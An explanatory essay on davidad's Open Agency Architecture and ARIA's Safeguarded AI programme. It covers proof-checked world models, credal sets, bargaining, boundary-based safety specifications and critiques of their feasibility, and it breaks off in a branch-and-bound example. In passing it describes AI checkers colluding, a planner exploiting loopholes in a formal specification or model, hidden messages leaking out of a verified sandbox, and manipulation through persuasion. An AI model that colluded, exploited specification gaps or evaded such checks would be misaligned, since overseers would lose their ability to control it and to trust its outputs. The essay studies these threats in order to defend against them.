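# Davidad's Open Agency Architecture: the proposal, the doubts about its feasibility, and its path into ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

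## What davidad proposed and why

The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It describes how to build a very powerful AI system whose proposed course of action must come with a mathematical proof of safety before anyone carries it out. The proof would be about a world model, an explicit formal description of how actions change the state of the world. People and AI systems would write this model together, and AI systems would search for a plan within it.

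David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, took a graduate degree at MIT at sixteen and co-invented the Filecoin storage network. According to his CV, he developed the OAA as a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute between 2021 and 2023. He then moved to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where the plan grew into the Safeguarded AI programme. He led the programme for almost three years before handing it to Nora Ammann, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026).

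### The question

Davidad first published the plan on 20 December 2022 in a forum post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he labelled an early draft. He asks how best to build an AI system that would help end the acute risk period ethically, without creating catastrophic risks of its own that are worse than the status quo. The acute risk period is the time when someone could build an AI that causes an existential catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents this.

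This question is narrower than the one many alignment researchers ask, because it doesn't call for an AI that shares human values or one that people could trust to run the world. *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad's August 2023 restatement, proposes giving the system a specification of what counts as a catastrophe and perhaps a handful of bounded jobs, such as supplying clean water. That would leave time to work on values. The system would still have to be powerful, because davidad accepts that ending the acute risk period takes dangerous capabilities. He wants to contain that power and restrict its use.

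davidad insists on proof because he reasons from something close to a worst case. Many different neural networks can score equally well in training, and he assumes that training may, by bad luck, produce the one with the worst consequences for humanity. Good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of safety, since a network can pass every test anyone thought of and fail on the next input. A proof about all inputs would also cover the ones nobody tested.

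### Drexler's agency, with a proof added

The name and much of the overall structure come from Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher known for his work in nanotechnology. *The Open Agency Model* (2023) contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. In the older one, a single agent holds the goals, makes the plans (perhaps in secret) and carries them out, and humans may get only one chance to set its goals. In an open agency, many systems and people share those jobs. Humans supply a goal as a prompt. A variety of generative models propose plans, most of which are discarded, while other models criticise the proposals and help people choose. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines. Drexler places no limit on the models' ability, so a very capable model could fill any of these roles.

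Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explainer that davidad proofread, credit Drexler with the proposal's name and many of its high-level ideas. Drexler's essay came out about two months after davidad's post, so davidad must have drawn on earlier work or conversation. Drexler had already argued for dividing advanced AI into services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which davidad's own institute published.

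AIs that check other AIs might collude. Davidad only partly agrees with Drexler about this risk. He finds it convincing that designers could make collusion very unlikely in a large, carefully constructed ensemble. But when there are only two AIs, as in schemes where a pair debate in front of a human judge, he agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's best-known pessimists, that collusion probably approaches certainty as the systems become superintelligent.

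So davidad has a small verified program, rather than AI critics, make the decisive check. An AI can search for a proof by any method, however clever, but the program decides whether the proof is valid. A false theorem therefore can't get past the checker even if the search heuristic is bad or treacherous, though such a heuristic can waste computing time.

### From a flooded city to a deployed policy

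davidad separates three activities: learning about the world and about what people want, planning against the resulting model, and acting in real time. MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, already has a split of this kind, since it learns a model of its game and plans inside that model. But DeepMind did not train MuZero's model to be readable, and the OAA depends on people being able to read theirs.

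Suppose the job is to restore clean water to a city after a flood has contaminated its supply. The residents, the hospitals and the farmers upstream all have a say in what happens next.

An agenda-setting system helps their representatives settle what is up for negotiation. Drinking water certainly is, but the farmers' irrigation rights may not be. Then AI services that davidad calls modellers draft the world model, which describes how water moves through the pipes, what chlorine does to bacteria, and how often pumps fail. They write it in pieces in a formal language, and human experts review the pieces roughly as programmers review each other's code. Other modellers work adversarially, looking for sequences of events that the current model allows but a human would find very surprising. This should catch errors such as sewage running uphill. A version-control system, like those programmers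 use to track changes, records who has approved what, who defers to whom, and where the experts have agreed to disagree.

The result is a large set of models, which lets the plan handle uncertainty that can't honestly be expressed as a single probability. The annex to the explainer writes this set as a pair of functions. One maps each state of the world to what an observer would see, and the other maps what came before to a set of probability distributions over what comes next.

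davidad puts a good deal of weight on human understanding here. A trained network will always contain more than its human readers can absorb, and he grants this. His proposal is to throw away whatever does not fit into human understanding and go forward with the part that does. He thinks that is feasible for world models and hopeless for policies, and his example is Go, where the rules fit on a page and the best play is beyond anybody. People would therefore read the model and the wishes, and leave the plan to the checker.

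Elicitors are AI services that help people turn wishes such as "clean water for everyone" into desiderata, which are formal statements in the language of the world model. One desideratum might require that every household receive a certain number of litres a day, with bacterial counts below a certain level. Other elicitors test the draft by producing sequences of events that satisfy every desideratum but that people would still hate, such as meeting the household quota by evacuating half the households. The stakeholders then add a desideratum that excludes that outcome. The desiderata need their own version control because they have to change whenever the world model does.

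The planning stage then uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, to produce candidate policies. A policy is a rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what the system has observed to what it does next. The training covers many weightings of the desiderata, because hospitals and farmers will rank them differently.

During training, a verified simulator exposes each policy to bad cases. It finds these cases using branch and bound, a method that splits the space of possibilities into regions, calculates a limit on how bad the outcome can be in each, and discards the regions that cannot contain the worst case. AI heuristics suggest where to split. For example, the simulator might find a second flood on the night the main pump fails, and the policy must then learn to cope with it.

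Training against bad cases is still only training. A model checker, a program that proves properties of everything a formal model allows, has to establish a statement of roughly this form:

P(φ | M, π) ≥ 1 − ε, for every model M in the set

Here π is the policy, φ is the desideratum (for example, that the households get their water) and ε is the probability of failure that the stakeholders will tolerate. The condition must hold for every model, so a policy that works in most versions of the world but poisons the city in one of them fails. If the checker succeeds, it produces a certificate, a mathematical object that the small trusted program can verify.

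Several policies may pass, and the hospitals may prefer one while the farmers prefer another. A bargaining solver works out what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and picks one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The August 2023 version names a rule, the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the policy that maximises the product of everyone's gains:

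(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Each u is what a stakeholder gets from the policy, and each d is what that stakeholder would get if the bargaining failed. For the failure case, davidad proposes a "random dictator", a stakeholder picked by lottery who then decides alone.

A commenter on that post pointed out a serious problem with this choice. Suppose one stakeholder in a thousand is a fanatic who, as dictator, would have a powerful AI inflict a million units of harm on each of the others. That possibility lowers everyone else's d by a thousand units, so they will accept very bad terms to avoid it. Such a lottery would be an odd way to decide what a city drinks, and a much worse way to decide the future of the world. The problem shrinks if safety desiderata bind every possible dictator before the lottery, but then people have to agree on those desiderata without the solver's help.

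Once a policy is selected, the stakeholders receive reports on where it would lead and where the world is heading without it. They then decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by a weighted majority vote. Kolly and Segerie also place conventional safety work at this stage, including attempts to break the policy and to interpret its inner workings. davidad does not think interpretability is strictly necessary if the model checking works, but he expects at least one stakeholder to ask for it.

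The top-level policy that is finally deployed makes high-level decisions. It decides to repair the eastern main, open the reserve wells and test the hospital supply first, and it delegates each job to a narrow policy trained for it. One might steer a repair robot, another run a treatment plant. Separate estimators combine the sensor readings into an estimate of the current state, so that the policies do not each interpret the sensors themselves. In a comment, davidad gives the top-level policy a life of days, after which human operators decide whether to redeploy it. The narrow policies expire much sooner, and the top-level policy decides whether to renew them.

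Ending the acute risk period would be harder than the water example. The same system would have to plan and carry out whatever keeps everyone else from building a catastrophic AI, on terms that governments had negotiated beforehand.

### Four hypotheses and a flop

davidad lists four assumptions on which the plan rests:

- Scientific Sufficiency: people and AI systems can build a world model accurate enough to end the acute risk period, and human experts can fully understand it.
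- Deontic Sufficiency: there is a set of harmful features, intelligible to humans, such that keeping all of them near zero makes existential safety highly probable, and keeping them there is feasible.
- Model-Checking Feasibility: AI-guided proof search can establish high-confidence bounds on what trained policies will do, soon enough for a sufficiently powerful coalition to gain by switching to this approach.
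- Time-Bounded Optimization: designers can limit the period over which a policy pursues its reward, so that even a very capable one avoids lock-in, a state of affairs that people cannot later undo.

He calls all four plausible but is "pretty confident" only of the last. In a comment he put the chance of the whole plan working in time at about 30%, and said he would love humanity to have a better one.

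His more striking claim is that if any of the four is false, people will find out before deployment, and the attempt will end as "a flop rather than a catastrophe". For model checking, this is true almost by construction, because if the checker cannot find a good enough bound, there is no certificate and the policy is not deployed. The claim is weaker for the two sufficiency hypotheses. A proof can be valid even if the world model omits something that matters or the list of harms is incomplete. Only the human reviewers and the AI services that search for surprising or hateful sequences of events can catch such an omission before deployment, and they are fallible. If they do their work well, a flop is likely, but the proof does not guarantee it.

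### The explainer, and OpenAI's alternative

The 2022 post is only a few pages long and assumes familiarity with several branches of mathematics. Kolly and Segerie published their much longer explainer on 19 April 2023 because they thought such an ambitious plan had too few public explanations. One of them recalled initially skimming the post for a quarter of an hour and concluding that there was no way it could work, before reconsidering. They based the explainer on conversations with davidad, who also wrote much of the annex.

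Kolly and Segerie compare the OAA with OpenAI's plan at the time, which was to build AI systems that could do alignment research. They call that a meta-level plan because it delegates the job of coming up with a plan. They call the OAA an object-level plan because it specifies the components and the assumptions, and people can test some of those assumptions early. They see two bets against the mainstream behind the OAA. One is that training language models on human ratings will not be enough to align them. The other is that taking an arbitrary trained network apart to see what it does will prove infeasible, so it is easier to build an understandable world model from the start.

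They acknowledge that the comparison with OpenAI's plan does not entirely favour davidad's. Writing the world model would itself require language models close to general intelligence. In 2023 they thought that a system able to write it would already be past the point of publishing papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which they treated as the threshold at which AI starts to improve itself. Help with alignment research looked much easier to get. They concluded that OpenAI's plan "may still be more realistic", and that davidad's architecture might even be one of the ideas that OpenAI's automated researchers would come up with.

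### Does it dodge the hard part?

The best-known objection to the OAA predates the proposal. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, made it on 12 July 2022 in a post that reviewed other researchers' plans one at a time. Under the heading "Eric Drexler & AI Services", he criticised Drexler's idea of splitting AI into separate services. Soares argued that either the split loses whatever makes intelligence powerful, leaving the services too weak to matter, or one of the services contains enough general intelligence to bring the entire alignment problem with it. He sees such a plan as an attempt to "route around" the central problems that leaves them unsolved.

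Davidad applied this dilemma to his own proposal. He had promised to fill the comment section with likely questions and his answers, and he included the objections he expected from Soares. He accepts the second half of the dilemma. The planning step does hold something like general intelligence, and the formal specification and model checking point it at the right objective. He also accepts that he is routing around the central problem, if that problem is building a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. Somebody will have to solve that eventually, but he justifies the OAA as a stopgap because time is short and the theory is progressing slowly.

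Drexler said that the objection confused two of his ideas. He said his argument about collusion assumed only that collusion between separate systems is fragile under conditions that designers can easily arrange, not that the systems had to be limited in intelligence.

Another commenter, who admitted to having at most skimmed the post, thought davidad had set the bar for the central problem too high. The commenter saw the hard part as building any system that gains a lot of understanding humans lack, in whatever fields an impressive real-world task requires, without killing everyone. Even a stopgap would have to solve that problem, which doesn't depend on deferring forever. The commenter guessed that the system would have to gain this understanding during the modelling. davidad disagreed, replying that modelling would mostly consolidate science people already have, while the superhuman ingenuity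 would go into engineering, which is part of the planning step and so is covered by the proof.

I think that answer is good for the finished policy but less complete for the planner. A commenter who restated part of the plan, expressly without defending it, observed that any system able to find a suitable policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem, because a powerful search will find any loophole in the formal statement. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes confining the planner. The search runs inside a formally verified computing environment, and a penalty on complex plans leaves little room for a hidden message to the outside. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require the planner to be well-intentioned.

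Soares also expected AI systems without such compartments to advance faster and end the world before slower, compartmentalized systems could save it. No proof can answer this objection. davidad's reply is political. He proposes effectively global limits on the computing power used for training, with monitoring to enforce them.

Soares himself was kinder to davidad than the borrowed objection suggests. The explainer ends with his verdict on the plan. He doubts that the technical hopes will work out, but considers davidad unusual for having any, and for having a plan that may be feasible if they do.

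## Can a world model be accurate enough to support proofs?

The OAA's proofs protect people only if the world model matches the real world. In davidad's full wording, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that people can feasibly train a purely descriptive or predictive, infra-Bayesian world model that "specifies enough critical dynamics accurately enough to end ...". A group of humans must also fully understand the model, in the way people understand existing science. A purely descriptive model contains no wishes about how the world should be, and an infra-Bayesian model uses sets of probability distributions rather than a single one.

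That combines several premises. The set has to contain something close enough to reality, and humans have to be able to read it. It also has to take little compute to run, as Kolly and Segerie point out, because AI systems will train policies inside it. These demands conflict, because extra detail may bring the model closer to reality but makes it slower to run and harder to read. If the modellers leave the detail out and widen the set to compensate, fewer policies will pass.

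### Two actions and a 1% limit

Let K be a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that if K contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. The guarantee for an action a is then:

p(harm | a) ≤ ε, for every p in K

In the flooded city example, the people will accept at most a 1% chance that the restored supply makes them ill, so ε is 0.01. Action A is to reopen the reserve wells, and action B is to treat river water. The engineers have one model in which the flood never reached the groundwater and another in which it did. K consists of these two models and all their weighted averages.

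| Action | Harm if groundwater is clean | Harm if groundwater is dirty | Average, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Worst case in K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reopen wells | 0.1% | 3% | 0.68% | 3% |
| B: treat river water | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.82% | 0.9% |

An ordinary Bayesian who gives clean groundwater a weight of 0.8 prefers A, whose average risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 3% = 0.68%, to B, whose average risk is 0.82%. Both averages are under the limit, but A far exceeds it in one of the models, so only B passes the worst-case test. The checker needs to check only the two original models here, because an average of two risks can't be higher than the larger one.

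The Bayesian's answer also depends heavily on the weights. B has the lower average risk if the weight on clean groundwater is below 0.75. If nobody in the city knows whether the weight should be 0.8 or 0.7, the average is a poor basis for choosing what people drink. This uncertainty about the weight is the Knightian uncertainty that davidad wants the model to express.

Suppose a factory upstream has leaked a solvent that the treatment works can't remove, and the modellers didn't think to include it. In that case B does harm 5% of the time. The certificate for B is still valid, because it covers only K, but it doesn't protect the people drinking the water. If the modellers had included the leak, B would have failed too, and the city would have had no approved action.

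### How much can the set contain?

The set K can include the true distribution even if nobody can specify it. No engineer could describe every bacterium in the pipes, but experiments might show that chlorine kills at least 99% of them under given conditions, and K can include every distribution consistent with that. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for problems of this kind. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they aim for good behaviour in an environment that has some easily computed properties, even if it is too complex to compute as a whole.

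davidad needs only part of their theory. He mostly means credal sets, which mathematicians have rediscovered many times under names such as "imprecise probability" and "robust Bayes". Kosoy and Appel's infradistributions are more general objects, as the entry on nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* explains.

He also used to share a common criticism of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who advocates provably beneficial AI. The criticism is that no formal model can prove anything about real-world effects, because a model is not the world it describes. He now agrees with Russell that good enough models are plausible, though he thinks they quite likely have to account explicitly for Knightian uncertainty.

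None of this deals with the solvent leak. Kolly and Segerie concede that infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve the problem of unknown unknowns, the facts that nobody has considered. It helps with possibilities that people can name but can't assign a probability to. Their example is an analyst who uses the Black-Scholes model, a standard model of financial prices, while knowing that a rare crisis could make it fail.

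A capable planner could make such gaps much more dangerous by looking for them. davidad argues that the central planner would have no independent knowledge of what the formal model omits, because it gets all its information from that model. He allows that an AI might deduce from the model that the real dynamics must differ from the best existing theory, but his intuition is that few exploitable holes of this kind exist.

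The explainer's version of the design weakens this defence because the first ideas for the policy search come from pretrained language models, whose training data includes much that is not in K. A starting policy could therefore bring knowledge of a real loophole into the search. The policy would still have to pass the checker, but the checker uses only the information in K.

Good predictions in ordinary use would not show that a world model is accurate enough to support proofs either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, since errors in observation, memory or dynamics can spread into unsafe decisions. For example, a water model might predict normal days correctly but fail to predict what happens during a leak.

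One partial remedy is to keep checking the model after deployment. ARIA's February 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), includes software that monitors whether incoming observations still fit the mathematical model. This could work well if a chemical sensor detects the solvent early, but it works badly if illness is the first sign. If the true failure rate were 5%, the city would have to use B 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. At least one failure in 59 uses would also be unsurprising if the approved model were right, since its 0.9% risk would produce that result about 41% of the time.

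### "Only" quantum chemistry and higher

The OAA's world model would cover many scales, each with its own scientific laws. Kolly and Segerie compare it to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, one set in a city and the other about space flight. If a robot is doing a chemistry experiment in a room, the model must include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. Without an experiment, it can usually leave out the microscopic level. Simulating even one room at the molecular level is computationally infeasible, and Kolly and Segerie don't know how much of the biosphere or human civilisation the model would need to include.

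They do specify the most fundamental level the model must cover: "We only need to model quantum chemistry and higher levels." The model can leave out more fundamental physics because a policy that passes the check will avoid interfering with it. For example, the checker would not need a unified theory of physics to reject a plan that might interfere with experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would reject the plan because the model could not show that the interference was harmless.

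davidad accepts that this would be one of the most significant scientific projects in history, but he believes it would cost less than CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The explainer gives no breakdown of the estimate. It does offer an intuition: people have already built Microsoft Flight Simulator and The Sims, future AI systems will be able to write such games quickly, and extracting the relevant science from two million papers would be only a bit harder. The comparison is too generous. A flight simulator has to be convincing to its players, whereas this model has to bound what happens under plans that no one has tried.

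A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation objected to the word "only", saying that researchers are nowhere near the completeness the plan requires. They can't reliably predict from quantum simulations whether a material will be a superconductor. Calculating how quantum mechanics affects the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores. A ten-cubic-centimetre strawberry contains 10²² such cubes.

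The chemist's deeper worry was what a superintelligent system would invent. People want such a system partly because it might find designs they could never reach by brute force. If it proposed a nanomachine that depended on a small force the usual approximations miss, the world model would have to capture that force before anyone could prove the machine safe.

Several people replied that the model was never meant to simulate everything. One described it as a very coarse projection of the world. Another guessed davidad would say that the system has to avoid hurting people locally and for a short time, so the model needs fine chemistry and physics but can use coarser economics and politics, and should not simulate millions of people. This answer is reasonable for economics, but it doesn't address the chemist's objection, because the model would still need detail in the field where the chemist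 said it was unavailable.

A third commenter suggested a specialised system for quantum chemistry, similar to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Such a system could make predictions with much less computation, but a proof also needs a limit on their error. The OAA needs a sound abstraction, a simplified description that still allows for everything the detailed system might do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a research goal and says they "remain challenging to construct".

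The chemist did not think the objection ruled out the whole plan, because the AI could give humans recipes to try under strict security instead of running experiments itself. That may be a sensible way to do chemistry, but it relies on containment and on the AI's honesty about its recipes, so it gives up part of what the proof was supposed to provide.

One commenter doubted that anyone could model societies, ecosystems or markets for long with reasonable fidelity, and added that the OAA would change the civilisation it was modelling. Short-lived policies reduce this problem because the model has to stay accurate only until the next review. However, Kolly and Segerie mention "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot" among the possible ways to end the acute risk period. The nanobots would need the missing chemistry, and the chatbot would need a good model of how people change their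 minds.

### The unknown software flaw

Another commenter considered a much smaller task, making a screen correctly show which Python program is running on a user's computer. An AI could make the screen wrong by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the defenders don't yet know about. The commenter asked whether the world model would have to contain every zero-day. If so, someone would have to formally verify the software and hardware, and if verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, the comparison with the Large Hadron Collider looks wrong.

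The commenter also suggested a solution, which a reply confirmed was closer to the idea. During training, the system rejects and penalises any action unless the model can rule out, with high confidence, that the action exploits a flaw. The model therefore doesn't need to list the flaws, and training favours simple actions that are easy to verify.

A guarantee about an action requires proving only that the action is extremely unlikely to trigger a dangerous flaw in the computer's code, whereas a guarantee about the computer's state would require proving that the code contains no such flaw. Opening a text file in the normal way might meet this standard even on a computer full of flaws, while sending the computer a strange sequence of network packets would not. The commenter agreed that guarantees about actions should be easier, but still guessed that no competitive method was on the horizon.

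That was in 2023. People are now applying the more demanding approach in limited areas. On its current *Safeguarded AI* web page, ARIA invites teams to build production-grade, security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to make such ambitious proofs tractable. Each proof comes with a stated threat model and assumptions. With such components, the world model would need to make pessimistic assumptions about less of the computer.

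### What caution costs

Rejecting everything uncertain is safe only in the sense that doing nothing is safe. The person who explained the approach to zero-days acknowledged in a footnote that "a sponge would do" if safety were the only requirement. They considered it a wide-open question how much useful work one can ask for under such a rule.

Small uncertainties about risk add up over a long plan. Suppose that repairing the city's water system takes 100 independent jobs, and that engineers know only that each has between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is then between about 1% and 9.5%. The true figure may be just under the 1% limit, but the checker has to use 9.5% and reject the plan. To get it approved, the engineers must measure the risks more precisely, make the jobs safer or do fewer of them.

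A sceptic who had discussed the plan with davidad in person raised a similar worry about a robot factory. They found it quite implausible that anyone could build and run one with a proof of safety, although they thought a useful AI should be able to do at least that. They also found it very implausible that a sufficiently good simulation would be as easy to make as the Large Hadron Collider. Davidad had told them about more specific tricks than the explainer contained, but these hadn't changed the sceptic's mind much.

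ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) set a more modest target, a proof of concept "in at least one narrow domain", such as balancing an electricity grid. Scientific Sufficiency is far easier to satisfy for a grid, since engineers already have equations, measurements and a fairly clear idea of what can go wrong. But success on a grid would be little evidence that anyone could model the actions needed to end the acute risk period.

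### Sixty years, or six?

The hypothesis also requires people to understand the model. Kolly and Segerie expected that it would probably need a new programming language, with humans verifying the model line by line. The language would have to combine very different kinds of mathematics, such as differential equations for flowing water and Markov chains for pumps that switch at random between working and broken. Davidad was looking for a common framework in category theory, which studies relationships between mathematical structures, and ARIA's mathematicians later took up the work.

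Hydrologists and doctors would then have to review models in this framework. According to the explainer, Kosoy said that only three people in the world fully understood the infra-Bayesian sequence. Good software can hide much of the mathematics, and AlgebraicJulia gives some reason for hope because it makes category theory usable by non-mathematicians. A reviewer still has to know what the set of distributions leaves out, because the omissions would include the solvent leak.

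One commenter guessed that building the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6. The explainer's fastest roadmap called for an international consortium by 2029. Another commenter thought davidad was aiming for "infeasible rigor". They proposed a less precise model and tests across a variety of simulated worlds, which they thought could give about 80% confidence instead of more than 95%. That would be easier, but it would bring back the reliance on testing that davidad wanted to avoid.

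These were guesses, and AI has since made some of the work easier. Reviewing progress after about two years, Segerie judged that language models able to write in PRISM, an existing language for probabilistic models, were "kind of already here". This should make the world model quicker to write, but measurements are still needed to find out whether the limits written into it are true.

### Two strawberries and a missing video game

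The commenter who restated part of the plan without defending it used the example of putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, with no other large-scale effect. Humans write a model that runs from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. They interpret it conservatively, as a convex set of models that they hope contains something close to reality. The theorem to prove is that, in every model in the set, a policy has a fairly high probability of producing the strawberries with no other large-scale effect.

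The "key hope" is that the set of models can be wide enough to expose a treacherous plan but narrow enough to let a useful one through. For any dangerous policy, at least one model should show the danger, so that the theorem can't be proved for that policy. But the models must also keep ordinary probabilities, because in a pure worst case the random motion of molecules due to heat could all happen in the most destructive way possible. No policy could cope with that, so the theorem has to let policies rely on such a coincidence being extremely unlikely.

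The commenter told davidad that this was a large part of the work, and that if the idea was sound, a much smaller example should show it. In the smallest version, the commenter said, it should be easy to see that only policies with some new, milder kind of optimisation satisfy the theorem. By the commenter's account, davidad agreed that this should be possible and said it was on his list. The example with the wells and the river doesn't meet the request, because its risks are given. A proper demonstration would have to derive them from a model and show that a planner with a reason to cheat gets caught.

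The explainer's roadmap included a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" for the third quarter of 2023, followed by a model of smart electricity grids. In his later review, Segerie marked the item "Nope". He argued that if the toy was simple, someone should have built it by then, and if it wasn't, people ought to know that. The lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending more "safe by design" research to policymakers.

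A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year had no idea what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario could mean, and Kosoy couldn't guess either when asked. The reader became very sceptical because the only part of the plan they knew something about seemed to be nonsense. Someone else supposed that the phrase meant running the whole safety workflow inside a video game, which would at least be a sensible experiment.

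ARIA later asked for roughly that in *Opportunity Seeds*, a January 2025 call for proposals that invited self-contained prototypes in progressively harder environments, "e.g. Atari games". ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 projects, including Kosoy's research agenda and a benchmark for safe planning, but none of their titles suggests an infra-Bayesian game.

Two results from 2026 come closer. One of them, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describes a working agent with lower worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best available policy) than classical reinforcement learning agents under Knightian uncertainty. This answers the complaint that nobody had implemented the theory.

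Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write every weight of small policy networks for three environments. A model checker then computed the exact probability that each policy met its requirement, and in all 18 runs the policy reached the best possible probability. In a separate test with a more complex safety requirement, training one policy on examples of optimal actions raised its accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate the requirement. After a round of feedback from the checker, it met the requirement again. However, Gross checks each policy against one precise model, so the experiment doesn't use a credal set or test whether reality lies inside one. Apparently nobody has yet combined policy checking with a test of whether the credal set contains reality in a toy world where the planner could gain by cheating.

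## Can safety be specified and proved?

Even if the world model is accurate enough, someone still has to specify formally which futures are safe, and then prove that a trained policy leads only to those.

davidad's Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns the writing down: keeping a set of understandable harmful features near 0 should be feasible and make existential safety highly probable. Each feature describes a finite trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions in the world model.

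Kolly and Segerie report davidad's analogy that keeping music below 80 decibels protects a listener's hearing without requiring a theory of music, even though the limit permits terrible music. davidad hopes people could agree on similar limits for the harms that could end humanity without first settling what a good future looks like. He would add a modest minimum of good things, such as everyone keeping the resources for at least their previous standard of living.

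### What crosses a boundary

Most of these limits would concern boundaries. davidad is optimistic about them largely because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, two alignment researchers who have tried to formalise the idea. The mathematical tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

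For a person, the inside might be the organs and thoughts, and the blanket the skin and senses. An observer who knows the exact state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. Under the plan, a knife through the skin would count as harm because it destroys this separation by letting the outside act directly on the organs.

In the explainer's annex, davidad expects such a measure to keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer. A tumour grows inside the blanket rather than entering from outside as an attacker or a virus does, so a system would have to cross the boundary itself to remove it. He accepts the omission because the hypothesis only has to deliver existential safety, and cancer doesn't threaten the species.

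A surgeon also crosses the boundary, as does a nurse giving a vaccine, so a usable rule needs a formal account of consent. That brings back some of the ethics that boundaries were supposed to avoid. Quarantine poses a different problem because it stops a virus from crossing one boundary by confining the people inside another. Kolly and Segerie expect the desiderata to conflict most of the time, which leaves the stakeholders to bargain.

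davidad makes an exception for the period just after deployment, while the system is building infrastructure on a planetary scale. During that time, only the difference that the system's own actions make to the features would count. Without the exception no policy could pass, because people would go on killing each other before the infrastructure was ready. But the checker would then also need to know what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

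### Can anyone judge a formal specification?

davidad raised one objection against himself. People don't carry a formal specification of their wishes in their heads, so they would have to judge any proposed one informally. They do this badly even when the text is only a few hundred lines long. Why not skip the specification and use their informal judgement on the plans directly?

Davidad replies that informal judgement is worse. People disagree with each other and with themselves, even about scenarios that ought to be equivalent, and judging a plan is harder than judging an outcome. He points to law, where increasingly formal definitions of what is definitely bad seem to have done a lot to reduce bad things. He hopes the best formal descriptions will be surprisingly compact, but if they are long, people could review them as they review code. By his account, Google's codebase has several billion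 lines, and at least three people have reviewed each one. AI assistants could help the reviewers, but he warns that reading a language model's explanation of a specification is no substitute for understanding the specification itself.

Both comparisons make the plan look a little more feasible than it is. When someone finds a loophole in a law, a judge can interpret the law sensibly and a parliament can amend it. Google's engineers find many of their mistakes by running the code. A specification for a powerful planner has to be right about the serious harms the first time, although short-lived policies would give people regular chances to correct smaller mistakes.

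AI translators may also introduce errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, concludes that translations from ordinary language into formal language are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning. For example, a resident might ask that every household get water every day, and the translation might require only that some household get water each day. A checker would accept a proof of that formula even if most of the city had no water. davidad's adversarial elicitors would have to catch the mistake.

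The survey also describes an experiment with agents that carry out transactions. Blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. This is relevant to the feasibility half of Deontic Sufficiency, because the system must also finish its job.

### A sentence that persuades

The commenter who asked about unknown software flaws thought computers were the easy case. They didn't know how anyone would begin to guarantee that a sentence won't persuade people in a way they would not have approved of beforehand.

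Boundaries do very little to rule out manipulation. A lie can be spoken at the same volume as a truth, so both pass the 80-decibel test, and neither damages the listener's Markov blanket. A rule against changing anyone's mind would exclude manipulation, but it would also stop the water system from telling residents to boil their water. Distinguishing manipulation from advice would require a world model that includes what the listener believes, how the sentence would change those beliefs, and which kinds of influence the listener would have accepted beforehand, though many people have no settled view on that.

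Designers could avoid the problem by letting the system send only notices that people have approved in advance. That might be enough for a waterworks, but it would rule out the explainer's very persuasive chatbot, along with any system that has to negotiate, teach or explain a new discovery.

Existing proofs about language are far more modest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of verification tools that uses a small classifier trained to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. The classifier has about 4,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Researchers rephrase a question in many ways, turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains all the lists. The verification tool must then prove that the classifier gives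 the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that turned the sentences into numbers, or the effect a sentence has on the person who hears it.

### Proof by splitting

The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis holds that a checker can bound what trained policies will do, and it relies on untrusted AI to guide the search. davidad requires that this AI affect only how much computation the checker needs, not its correctness. A small calculation shows how this is possible.

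Testing a thousand values of x can't prove that x − x² ≤ 0.6 for every x from 0 to 1, because infinitely many values would remain untested. Branch and bound covers all of them by calculating an upper limit for a whole interval at once. If x lies between a and b, then x is at most b and x² is at least a², so x − x² can't exceed b − a².

| Interval | Limit b − a² | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1 | Too high, so split |
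| [0, 0.5] | 0.5 | Passes |
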